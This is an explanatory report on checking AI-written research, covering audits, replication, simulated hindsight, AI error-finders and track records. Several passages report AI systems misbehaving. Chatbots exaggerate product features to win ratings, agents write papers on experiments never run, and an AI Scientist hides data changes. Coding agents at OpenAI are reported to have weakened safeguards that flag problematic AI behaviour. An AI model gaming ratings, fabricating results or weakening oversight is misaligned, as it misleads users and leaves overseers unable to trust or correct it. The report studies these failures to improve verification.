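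Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as another source of known outcomes. The developer already has the answer, which the model can't have read. In one version, an agent receives the notes, code and other records of a real project up to some point and continues the work, which the developer compares with what the human researchers did. In another, non-experts work with AI agents to solve a problem that experts have already solved. This shows which kinds of teamwork and review lead to correct results.

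This is a proposal for experiments, without results. The test by Kirgis's team, in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers, uses a similar principle. The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can test every answer, including those to obscure questions that outsiders would ignore. The developer can also use finished projects to check whether training an agent on one kind of task has improved its work on another kind that is harder to judge.

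A model whose training data ends in January 2026 can be tested that December only on results at most 11 months old. Hardly anyone will have checked those results, so some of the official answers will be wrong. An older model can be tested on research from several years ago, whose errors have had more time to surface, but its mistakes may differ from those of the newest model. Bowkis and colleagues propose using weaker models with earlier cutoffs in some experiments because this makes more finished research available.

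A late publication date isn't a complete safeguard either. Researchers often present results at conferences or post drafts long before publication, and an agent with internet access can look up the answer. Rasool and colleagues separately tested their model on 218 papers that became public after its base language model's cutoff, and got a correlation of 0.651. But their own training used papers and citation counts from as late as 2025, so they don't claim that the result shows how well the model would predict the future.

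Published projects are also mostly successes, so an agent that always predicts that the method will work would score well on them, even though most ideas researchers try may fail. Including abandoned projects would help, provided someone had kept the records and knew why each project failed.

### Simulated hindsight

A developer can also try showing evaluators the consequences of a model's output before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots that advise shoppers. In ordinary training on human feedback, a shopper rates the advice right after receiving it and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. A chatbot can raise that rating by making the shopper too optimistic, for instance by saying that a television has a feature it lacks.

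Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds a step before the rating. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the shopper rates the advice. The simulation uses the facts about the product and ignores the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, although it can still influence what the shopper buys.

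An AI model played the shoppers during training and supplied about 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero, whereas both rose with ratings given in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked what the shopper needed, and up to 1 if it met the need at the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

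| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one misled them. The benefit also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up statements, the model trained in hindsight on shopping advice averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

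Outcomes are much harder to simulate for research than for shopping. The shopping simulator had a table of each product's true features, which showed whether a television had the 8K screen a shopper needed. No such table exists for an untested scientific claim. To simulate a replication of the pneumonia classifier, a language model would have to predict how the classifier would perform at another hospital. If the language model had the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the paper, the simulated replication would succeed and the evaluator would become more confident in a false result.

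Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because the chatbot's answers don't influence the simulator's errors. That removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator about what will happen, but training can still reward advice that works only in the simulation. If the simulator consistently makes the mistake of predicting that results from a certain statistical method will replicate well, agents will learn to use that method.

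The approach is more promising where the reviewer can be shown some real consequences. A developer could hold back X-rays from one hospital, run the agent's classifier on them, and show the reviewer the result before asking for a rating. The reviewer would see a result of 80% next to the paper's claim of 94%. The test takes minutes, but it reveals only failures the developer thought to collect data for.

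### How the routes compare

| Training or test signal | Delay before it can score new work | What it measures | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual verdicts on the agent's work | Months to decades, or forever | Errors that people find and report | Make claims that nobody will test |
| Reward model trained on citations | Almost none | Predicted popularity | Choose fashionable topics, add impressive detail or invent results |
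| Reward model trained on replications or retractions | Almost none | Resemblance to work that failed or drew an investigation | Hide the warning signs without fixing the work |
| Finished research | None once the answers are collected | Agreement with what human researchers found | Look up the answer or guess what usually gets published |
| Simulated hindsight | Minutes | Success in the simulation | Use methods that the simulator wrongly favours |

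The fast signals avoid the wait by replacing the verdict with a prediction, an old answer or a simulation, but a model trained on a substitute will learn to exploit any difference between it and the truth. Where people test the work, actual verdicts have the fewest such differences, but most work gets no verdict.

Because the signals have different weaknesses, a developer can train on one and keep another as a check. If the predicted impact of an agent trained on citations rises while its accuracy on finished research stays flat, the agent has probably learned to sound promising. The check stops being independent once the developer also trains on it or keeps adjusting the training until the agent passes.

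## Checking capacity, audits and faster discovery

Actual verdicts are scarce because people have limited time to check papers. Suppose the experts in a field can make 100 thorough checks a month, and a fifth of the AI-written papers in that field are wrong. If AI systems write 500 papers a month, coverage is 20%. If they write 5,000, it is 2%. Suppose also, for the table, that the experts pick papers at random and that checking a wrong paper exposes the error 80% of the time.

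| Each month | 500 papers | 5,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong papers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors exposed | 16 | 16 |
| Errors still hidden | 84 | 984 |

The experts find 16 errors a month in both cases, so the count of reported errors stays the same while the number of hidden errors rises almost twelvefold. Keeping coverage at 20% would take 1,000 checks a month.

### Measuring the error rate with a random audit

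The same experts can still find out what share of the papers are wrong. In a random audit, they thoroughly check papers picked by chance. If they check n papers and the true error rate is e, their result will be within this margin of e about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

With n = 300 and e = 0.2, the margin is 4.5 percentage points. The total number of papers doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a large part of the total, which makes the margin smaller. Three months of checks are therefore enough to measure a 20% error rate to within about 5 points, whether AI systems wrote 1,500 papers in that time or 15,000. But high volume makes it impossible to correct every wrong paper. With 15,000 papers, the audit would show that about 3,000 are wrong but identify only about 60 of them.

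The sample has to come from a complete list of what the AI system produced. Someone other than the developer should draw it after the papers are finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the papers in it. The checkers also have to finish checking every paper in the sample. If they skip the difficult ones, the result applies only to papers that are easy to check.

Imperfect checks distort the result, but the experts can correct for this if they know how often they make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong papers and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones. If 40% of the papers are wrong, they will reject 35% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05). With s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and r for the share of papers rejected, the corrected error rate is

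e = (r − f) / (s − f)

which gives (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 40%. The correction also widens the margin of error, from 4.5 to about 6 points in the example of a 20% error rate.

The time and money needed depend on what a thorough check involves. In First Proof's second round, each solution took a day and a half of expert time to check. At that rate, 300 checks would take one person about two years. Replicating laboratory work is far more expensive. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that replicating a biomedical paper costs roughly $75,000, so replicating 300 would cost $22.5 million.

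A sample of 300 is also too small to measure rare errors. If one paper in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, the sample has only a 26% chance of including one. Even if the experts find no dangerous mistakes in 300 papers, up to about 1% of all papers could contain one, which would be 50 papers a month at the higher volume. A developer who wants an equally precise error rate for each of ten fields needs ten samples of this size.

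### Evidence that research volume is growing

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that adopting language models was associated with 36.2% more output on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Researchers use these three repositories to post papers before peer review.

These figures may be weak evidence of AI's effects. Kusumegi's team couldn't see when researchers started using AI, so it dated adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out that a researcher is more likely to have a paper flagged in a month when they post several. The estimated adoption date therefore tends to fall in a productive period, and output seems to rise around it even if AI has no effect. They found similar patterns when they assigned adoption dates at random, when they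 used neutral keywords in place of signs of AI, and when they looked at years before ChatGPT.

Submissions can be counted without detecting AI use, but the counts don't show how much of the growth AI caused. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, almost four per paper. Few of these reviews were probably thorough checks. If each submission needed a day and a half of expert time, checking them all would take one person about 130 years. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites several observational studies that link AI to growth in submissions, but warns that easier production doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the increase.

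Fully automated systems could add much more. FARS, which wrote 100 papers in its first 228 hours, had produced more than 166 after about 417 hours, according to Pal and Mueller (2026) in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. At that rate, roughly 290 papers a month, two copies of FARS would exceed the 500 papers in the example and 18 copies would exceed the 5,000.

Scientists also report that testing can't keep up with new hypotheses. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time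 checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. It also asked about untested hypotheses rather than unchecked papers, but testing hypotheses and checking papers require the same laboratories and experts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

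Reviewers are also losing complex writing as a sign of a paper's merit. Kusumegi and colleagues found that it used to go with better assessments of merit, but that in AI-assisted papers it goes with worse ones. They expect editors and reviewers to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would direct even more of the checking away from good papers by little-known authors, and would let errors by well-known authors through more easily.

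### When volume makes the checks worse

The example so far assumes that each check stays equally thorough. Liu and colleagues model what happens when reviewers respond to a heavier load by taking shortcuts. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful and shallow assessment. As acceptance-oriented papers pile up, shallow reviews save more time. The spread of shallow reviews then makes acceptance-oriented papers more rewarding to write. A community can get stuck in this state because an author or reviewer who changes behavior alone is worse off.

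If y is the share of reviews that are shallow, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work over exploratory work is α + βy. Suppose α = −3 and β = 4. Acceptance-oriented work then pays 3 units less when all reviews are careful and 1 unit more when all are shallow. Now let the conference guarantee a careful review for a random share a of papers. The advantage becomes

α + β(1 − a)y

Even if all other reviews are shallow (y = 1), exploratory work is rewarded more once a exceeds 1 + α/β, which is 25% in this example.

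An audit meant to change authors' behaviour in this way has to grow with the number of papers. A quarter of 500 papers is 125 audits a month, but a quarter of 5,000 is 1,250. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured α and β for a real conference. A smaller share would also be enough if a failed audit cost the author more than one acceptance, for example by triggering checks of all their other papers. But an audit large enough to measure the error rate may still be far too small to deter anyone.

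### Replicating influential claims first

A random audit spends most of the experts' time on papers that few people will use. They could instead replicate the papers whose errors would waste the most work. IFP estimates the return on this as

return ≈ P × A × C / R

P is the chance that the replication overturns the study, and A is the amount of later research, measured in papers, that overturning it would save from being wasted. C is the cost of an average new paper, and R is the cost of the replication. A return of 1 means that a dollar spent on the replication does as much good as a dollar spent on new research.

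IFP estimates that a typical paper funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) costs about $300,000 and a replication about $75,000. It assumes that a failed replication reduces a paper's citations by 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years. Few citations represent real reliance on a paper, so preventing them saves little work. For a paper with 50 expected citations, IFP's result implies that A is about 0.36. With P = 0.11, the return is 0.11 × 0.36 × 300,000 / 75,000, or 0.16.

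| Expected citations in 15 years | Chance that a replication overturns the study | Return three years after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 20% | 1.36 |
| 600 | 33% | 7.77 |

Replication also returns less the later it happens, because an average paper has received almost half its citations by its sixth year. Replicating the paper in the second row after six years instead of three lowers the return from 1.36 to 0.71. Ordinary grants are often too slow, because they can take one to two years to go from idea to funding. IFP suggests faster grants, and votes or bounties that let scientists flag influential findings they doubt. It estimates that about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers the NIH funds each year would be worth replicating, at a cost of $675 million, or 1.4% of the agency's budget.

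The weakest assumption is that researchers will respond to a failed replication. In the three studies described earlier, the largest decline in citations was 14%. If citations fall by that much instead of 35%, the returns in the table drop by about 60%, and the second row falls to roughly 0.5. If no researchers change course, the return is zero. The 11% is also uncertain because it comes from 110 reports that reanalysed existing data and did not repeat the experiments. On the other hand, the formula counts only wasted research and leaves out patients who receive a harmful treatment.

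If AI agents can do the follow-up studies for $3,000 each, the budget in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, a failed replication saves a hundredth as much money. The return in the last row falls from 7.77 to 0.08 unless replication becomes cheaper too. Preventing harm to patients would then be a much better reason to replicate than saving research funds.

Targeted replications can't show how common errors are, because experts choose papers they already doubt. All 31 suspicious claims about fruit flies failed to replicate, but that did not mean the whole field was wrong. Experts with 100 checks a month could use 25 on a random sample and 75 on influential papers, which would give them 300 random checks a year.

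### AI agents that repeat experiments

If AI can write papers cheaply, it may also be able to replicate them cheaply. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Faraday to replicate papers by directing a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5.

In each of 310 tasks, an agent receives one of 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science, with one results figure removed. The agent has one hour and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip to recreate the figure by running the experiment. If the original experiment is too large, the agent runs a smaller version that tests the same thing.

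A second AI agent then spends ten minutes inspecting the code, the logs and the original figure. It scores how closely the new figure matches the original, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. To check whether these scores agreed with expert judgement, Falck's team collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were studying for one.

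Faraday trained on 242 machine-learning tasks. On the other 68, which came from papers on AI for science, it scored an average of 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5. It outperformed both on 60% of these tasks. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was also less likely to hard-code its outputs or take shortcuts that made its results look better.

Computing costs are low enough to run many attempts. One H200 chip can run seven an hour, or about 5,000 a month, which would be enough to try one figure from every paper in the larger example. The coding agent and the judge cost extra.

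An agent that writes its own code, working only from the paper's description, can also find errors that a rerun would miss, such as the pneumonia classifier's faulty data split. It might put each patient's X-rays in just one set and get 82% instead of 94%.

But the study measured how well agents recreate known results, not whether they expose false ones. Two of the judge's five scores reward agreement with the original paper. If that paper were wrong, an agent that did the experiment properly would lose points on both, so training could teach agents to aim for the published answer. The honesty score should discourage outright cheating, but an agent could still try several reasonable settings and keep the one whose result matches the paper. Falck's team could test for this by including papers with known errors.

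A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have misread the description, run out of time or shrunk the experiment so much that the effect disappeared. This approach covers only research that runs on a computer. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, who says that machines can still perform only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

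### What AI error-finders catch

Reading a paper for errors takes less work than repeating its experiments, but the text may not contain evidence of the error. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, *PNAS*, October 2026) tested this directly in the audit cited earlier, where accuracy rose from 53.7% with manuscripts alone to 81.5% with code and logs.

Luo and colleagues gave two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, an invented task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes. The team looked for five kinds of flaw: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, reporting only the best results, and replacing or altering the dataset without saying so. Some flaws occurred naturally, but the team planted all the cases of leaked data and misused metrics, for example by changing the code so that the training set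 included the test set. An AI auditor then judged whether each project had a given flaw. About half of the projects were flawed.

Another experiment shows why the manuscripts were so uninformative. The team gave the AI Scientist v2 five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system chose that project in 49% of trials, but never when the scores were in their original order. A paper about that project would report its good test score, but the evidence against it would be only in the logs.

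Accuracy alone doesn't show how useful an auditor is, because it combines missed errors and false alarms into one number. The study's 2025 preprint reports the two rates separately. It covered four of the five flaws and used a Gemini model from May 2025.

| What the auditor saw | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All four flaws, manuscript only | 47% | 44% |
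| All four flaws, with code and logs | 78% | 30% |
| Leaked data, manuscript only | 47% | 56% |
| Leaked data, with code and logs | 83% | 22% |

Suppose an auditor with the overall rates examines 5,000 papers, 1,000 of them wrong. With only the manuscripts, it flags 470 wrong papers and 1,772 correct ones, so 21% of its flags are right. Experts would do almost as well by choosing papers at random. With code and logs, it flags 783 wrong papers and 1,200 correct ones. Experts who check 100 of these flagged papers would examine about 39 wrong ones, compared with about 20 if they chose at random.

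The auditor in the published version seems better. Judging by its overall scores, it caught roughly 79% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound projects. At those rates, about 55% of its flags in this example would be right. Newer models may do better. But this auditor had rules written for each flaw, and Luo and colleagues warn that it may miss other kinds of flaws or ones that leave no trace in the logs. Their proposal that journals and conferences require these files also has drawbacks, since the files take up storage and some systems are proprietary.

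AI reviewers can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. The AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

Scores like these are a poor guide to which papers people should check. Pal and Mueller built a tool that uses AI reviews to help people decide which of FARS's papers to read closely. Of the 103 papers they analysed, 75.7% scored between 5 and 6, so the scores hardly distinguish most of them. The tool also shows weaknesses that recur across papers, such as poor comparisons with existing methods, which may be more useful because one person can then look for the same weakness in many papers.

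### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is the one method whose coverage doesn't have to fall as volume grows. A proof checker such as Lean can check 5,000 proofs as reliably as 50, even if the system that wrote them often makes mistakes.

Most of the cost comes earlier, in producing a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* allowed AI systems $300 per problem. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. That takes less time than checking the proof, but the experts still couldn't check 5,000 statements thoroughly. They could audit a random sample to estimate how many are wrong.

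Few results outside mathematics can be proved this way. Someone could correctly prove that the pneumonia classifier's code never puts the same image in both sets. But different images of the same patient could still end up in both, unless someone had thought to rule that out in the statement being proved.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

All these estimates depend on s, the share of errors that the checks catch. A developer can measure s by planting known errors and counting how many the checkers find. Suppose the developer plants 50 errors in a set of papers, and the checkers find 35 of them (70%) along with 140 real errors. If they are equally good at finding real errors, the papers contain about 140 / 0.7 = 200 real errors, and the checkers missed about 60. With only 50 planted errors, s could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%, which would mean between about 170 and 245 real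 errors.

The larger risk is that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. A careful reader can catch a number in a table that has been changed to contradict the text, but few readers would notice an unsuitable dataset. Suppose the checkers have found 140 real errors. If they find 70% of planted errors but only 35% of real ones, they have missed 260 of 400 real errors, not the 60 that the planted-error rate would suggest. Using real errors that earlier reviewers overlooked, such as those that surfaced late, makes the test more realistic, but it still can't include kinds of error that nobody has discovered. The developer also has to keep a list of the altered papers and remove them before anyone relies on them.

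Luo and colleagues tested AI systems in a related way, by giving each one a dataset in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong. A legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70% on such data. In their preprint, the AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. In these runs it had used data it had generated itself or only part of the supplied data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. It had not trained on the test data. The scores were so implausibly high that people could tell something was wrong without reading the code.

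### Comparing two checkers

Another method, capture–recapture, estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

For papers, two checkers examine the same set separately. If the first finds a wrong papers, the second finds b, and m papers are on both lists, the estimated total is

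N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose two checkers examine the same 300 papers. The first finds 40 wrong papers and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first checker found two-thirds of the second's 30, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of all the wrong papers. That gives an estimate of 60 wrong papers (40 × 30 / 20), or 20% of the 300. Together the checkers found 50 (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about 10.

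The experts have to confirm the flagged errors first. If the first checker's list also contained 20 false alarms that weren't on the second checker's list, the estimate would rise to 60 × 30 / 20 = 90.

The formula also assumes that an error one checker misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Two AI checkers that run on the same model violate this assumption. Suppose 90 of the 300 papers are wrong, but 30 of them contain a kind of error that the model never detects. Both checkers can find errors only in the other 60. They produce the same lists as before, so the formula again gives 60. The estimated error rate is still 20%, but the true rate is 30%, and the checkers have missed 40 wrong papers instead of 10.

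In the extreme case, both checkers find the same 40 papers. The formula then gives 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which suggests that they found every error, but they may just have made the same mistakes.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. In the example with 90 wrong papers, the correlation between what the two checkers find is about 0.32. Kohli's models, which came from seven developers, had an average correlation of 0.39, though on much simpler tasks.

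Checkers with very different strengths cause the opposite problem. If one mainly finds coding errors and the other mainly finds weak arguments, their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. With 10 papers on both lists instead of 20, the estimate doubles to 120.

Planted errors can reveal some shared blind spots. Suppose the capture–recapture estimate implies that the first checker finds two-thirds of errors and the second finds half. If they miss errors independently, about 10 of 60 planted errors should escape both checkers (60 × ⅓ × ½). If 25 escape both, the checkers probably share a blind spot, and the capture–recapture estimate of the total number of errors is too low. This test works only for the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

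A better test is to examine a random sample of the papers that both checkers passed, using a method that doesn't depend on the model, such as replication with new data. In the example, both checkers passed 250 of the 300 papers. If 10 of those are wrong, a sample of 50 should contain about 2 of them, and if 40 are wrong, it should contain about 8. Errors found later in papers that both checkers passed are also evidence of a shared blind spot, but they may take years to appear. Replicating 50 papers costs much more than running a third AI checker, but it can reveal errors that every available model would miss.

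## Building a track record for an AI research system

Audits, replications and late discoveries of errors produce verdicts on single papers. To judge the AI system that wrote the papers, someone has to collect these verdicts in a track record, a dated list of the system's past outputs that shows which ones people checked and what they found.

### What to write down, and when

A developer should log every output as soon as the system produces it, before anyone knows how it will turn out, because someone who compiles the list later will mostly remember the major successes and failures. If an agent starts 40 projects and abandons 35, the log should have 40 entries, since the five finished papers alone would make the agent look more reliable than it is. For a similar reason, medical researchers register trials before enrolling patients.

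The entries for the pneumonia classifier might look like this:

| Entry | When to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | On completion | Paper and code for an X-ray classifier |
| Exact model version, tools and instructions | On completion | A dated version, with the full text of the instructions |
| What the AI did | On completion | The agent wrote the code and the text, and two people edited the introduction |
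| Checks before release | On release | Two reviewers read the text and tables, and nobody read the code |
| First follow-up | Six months after release | No test and no reported error |
| Second follow-up | One year after release | One rerun of the code, which gave the same 94% |
| Third follow-up | Three years after release | One replication on new data, which gave 80% |
| Defect, severity and date of report | On discovery | Same patients in both data sets; major; 14 months after release |

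Studies of AI models often leave out the exact version. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that only seven gave a dated version or something equally precise. A product name isn't enough to identify a model, because the company can change the model behind the name or send some requests to another model. Iacono mentions that Anthropic could pass requests for its Fable 5 model to Opus 4.8 when they triggered a safeguard. Without the exact version, an error by Opus 4.8 could end up in Fable 5's record.

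The developer also has to define defects and their severity before anyone reports an error. On a simple scale, an error is minor if it changes no conclusions, major if it changes a conclusion, and critical if it could get someone hurt. Staff who set the scale after seeing an embarrassing error might be tempted to classify that error as minor.

On each follow-up date, someone looks up every output in the log, or a random sample if there are too many, and records which tests it has passed and which it has failed. Fixed dates also let the developer compare two versions at the same age, which avoids the censoring that made recent kernel bugs look short-lived.

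The agents shouldn't be able to edit the log. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. A developer that wants to keep its log confidential can publish a cryptographic hash of it every day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who sees the log years later can then confirm that nobody has rewritten it.

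### A proposal for AI companies

Chan and colleagues offer the fullest plan for such a record. It is one of the 14 metrics they propose for companies that use AI in their own research, and they call it "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company could sample outputs such as proposed code changes, analyses of experimental data and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. Staff would record the details of human review mentioned earlier, how much AI helped the reviewer, and whether each defect was found during review, between review and use, or only once the output was in use. The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

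Suppose a company samples 200 code changes. Reviewers find 24 defects, tests before release find another 6, and users find 4 over the next six months. Reviewers caught 24 of the 34 known defects, or 71%. This figure can only fall as more defects surface. If another 10 are still hidden, reviewers caught 24 of 44, or 55%.

Chan and colleagues point out several limitations. Comparisons between companies could mislead, because companies may define a defect differently and "human review" may mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. The tests and monitoring that expose defects may also work better on human errors than on AI errors. The results could embarrass a company, which is a reason to share them only with auditors or certain government officials. Chan and colleagues also think this metric would take companies more effort than any of their others for tracking oversight.

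One proposal is to break the results down by level of oversight, but this could mislead a company that reviews its riskiest outputs most carefully. If 20 of 100 carefully reviewed outputs are defective and reviewers find 16 of the defects, the recorded rate is 16%. If 5 of 100 unreviewed outputs are defective and one defect surfaces by accident, the recorded rate is 1%. Careful review would seem to be associated with much worse work, partly because the reviewed outputs were riskier and partly because more of their defects were found. To avoid this, the company can choose at random which outputs get a careful review.

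Chan and colleagues also interpret a rise in defects as a sign that companies are falling behind on the oversight they need, but a company that searches harder will record more defects. If the true defect rate stays at 10% and a new AI reviewer raises the share of defects found from 30% to 60%, the recorded rate rises from 3% to 6%. The company can tell these two causes apart if it regularly plants errors and measures what share its checks catch.

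### How much a clean record proves

Suppose experts thoroughly check n randomly chosen outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is e, this happens with probability (1 − e)^n. The upper limit on e, at 95% confidence, is the error rate that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

Thirty clean checks put the error rate below about 10%, 300 put it below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. First Proof's referees needed a day and a half per solution. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take one expert about 20 years.

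One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. An expert who finds one error in 300 outputs can therefore say only that the rate is below 1.6%.

The limit on the error rate also depends on the checks' sensitivity, s, which is the fraction of errors they catch. After n clean checks, the limit is 3/(sn). With s = 0.8, 300 clean checks give a limit of 1.25%, and a limit of 1% takes 375 checks.

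The same reasoning applies to outputs that nobody has deliberately checked, with the detection probability d in place of s. If d is 0.2, then 300 outputs without a reported error put the error rate below 5%. If d is 0.02, the upper limit is about 50%, which rules out little.

All these limits assume the outputs fail independently. If the papers come in groups of three that share a method and fail together, 300 checks may provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit is then 3%.

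### Correcting for errors that haven't surfaced

A system has produced 400 outputs, and after six months people have found errors in 8 of them. The known error rate is 2%. But if only 20% of errors surface within six months, the best estimate is 8 / 0.2 = 40 wrong outputs, or 10%.

The 20% is usually a guess, and the estimated error rate depends heavily on it. Even if the guess were exactly right, the error rate would be uncertain, because 8 is a small number and could easily have been 5 or 12. The last column of this table shows this remaining uncertainty.

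| Share of errors that surface within six months | Estimated wrong outputs | Estimated error rate | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 40% | 17–78% |
| 10% | 80 | 20% | 9–39% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 4–20% |
| 40% | 20 | 5% | 2–10% |

Halving the guess doubles the estimate, so the errors from guessing too low and too high don't cancel out. If the true share is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the estimate is either 80 wrong outputs or about 27, which averages about 53. Using the average share of 20% would give only 40.

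A developer could estimate the share of errors found by a given age, 20% here, from an older version whose outputs have had years of follow-up. This assumes that people find the new version's errors just as quickly, but in the tests of AI checkers described earlier, stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch. Suppose the older version had 16 known errors in 400 outputs at the same age, which implies 80 wrong outputs. The new version has 8 in 400, so its error rate seems to have halved. But if people have found only 10% of its errors, it also has 80 wrong outputs and hasn't improved.

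With a random audit, the developer can estimate the error rate without guessing d, the share of errors that have surfaced. If experts thoroughly check 100 of the 400 outputs and find 10 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a range of about 5% to 18%. This is slightly more precise than an estimate from the 8 late discoveries, even if the developer knew that d was exactly 20%. The developer can also count how many of the 10 errors outsiders had already reported, which gives a first estimate of d. If outsiders had reported two, the estimate is 20%, but with only 10 errors the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The developer would have to combine several audits before using the estimate of d to correct later counts.

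### Records that exist

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how often AI agents succeed at everyday research tasks. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with EconoTimes reporting 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

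The 25% figure for complex inference coding tasks covers only tasks the agents finished without help, so some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Udinmwen (2026) may therefore overstate the failure rate by writing, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

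The same post explains how OpenAI judged success at that time. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had ended, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change the result a lot. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeeded, the reported success rate is 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. OpenAI called these measurements preliminary and had updated its method by November.

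Success at the end of a task also doesn't mean the work is sound. The pneumonia agent delivered a working program and a finished paper, so a classifier could reasonably have counted the task as a success. To learn how often this happens, OpenAI would have to revisit a sample of successful tasks months later and report how many had turned out to contain defects.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that its Claude models lead. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't show how much of the work is right.

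No AI company appears to publish regular figures on defects found after release. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. The closest thing to a public record of errors found late comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems, and it keeps a dated history of changes to them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

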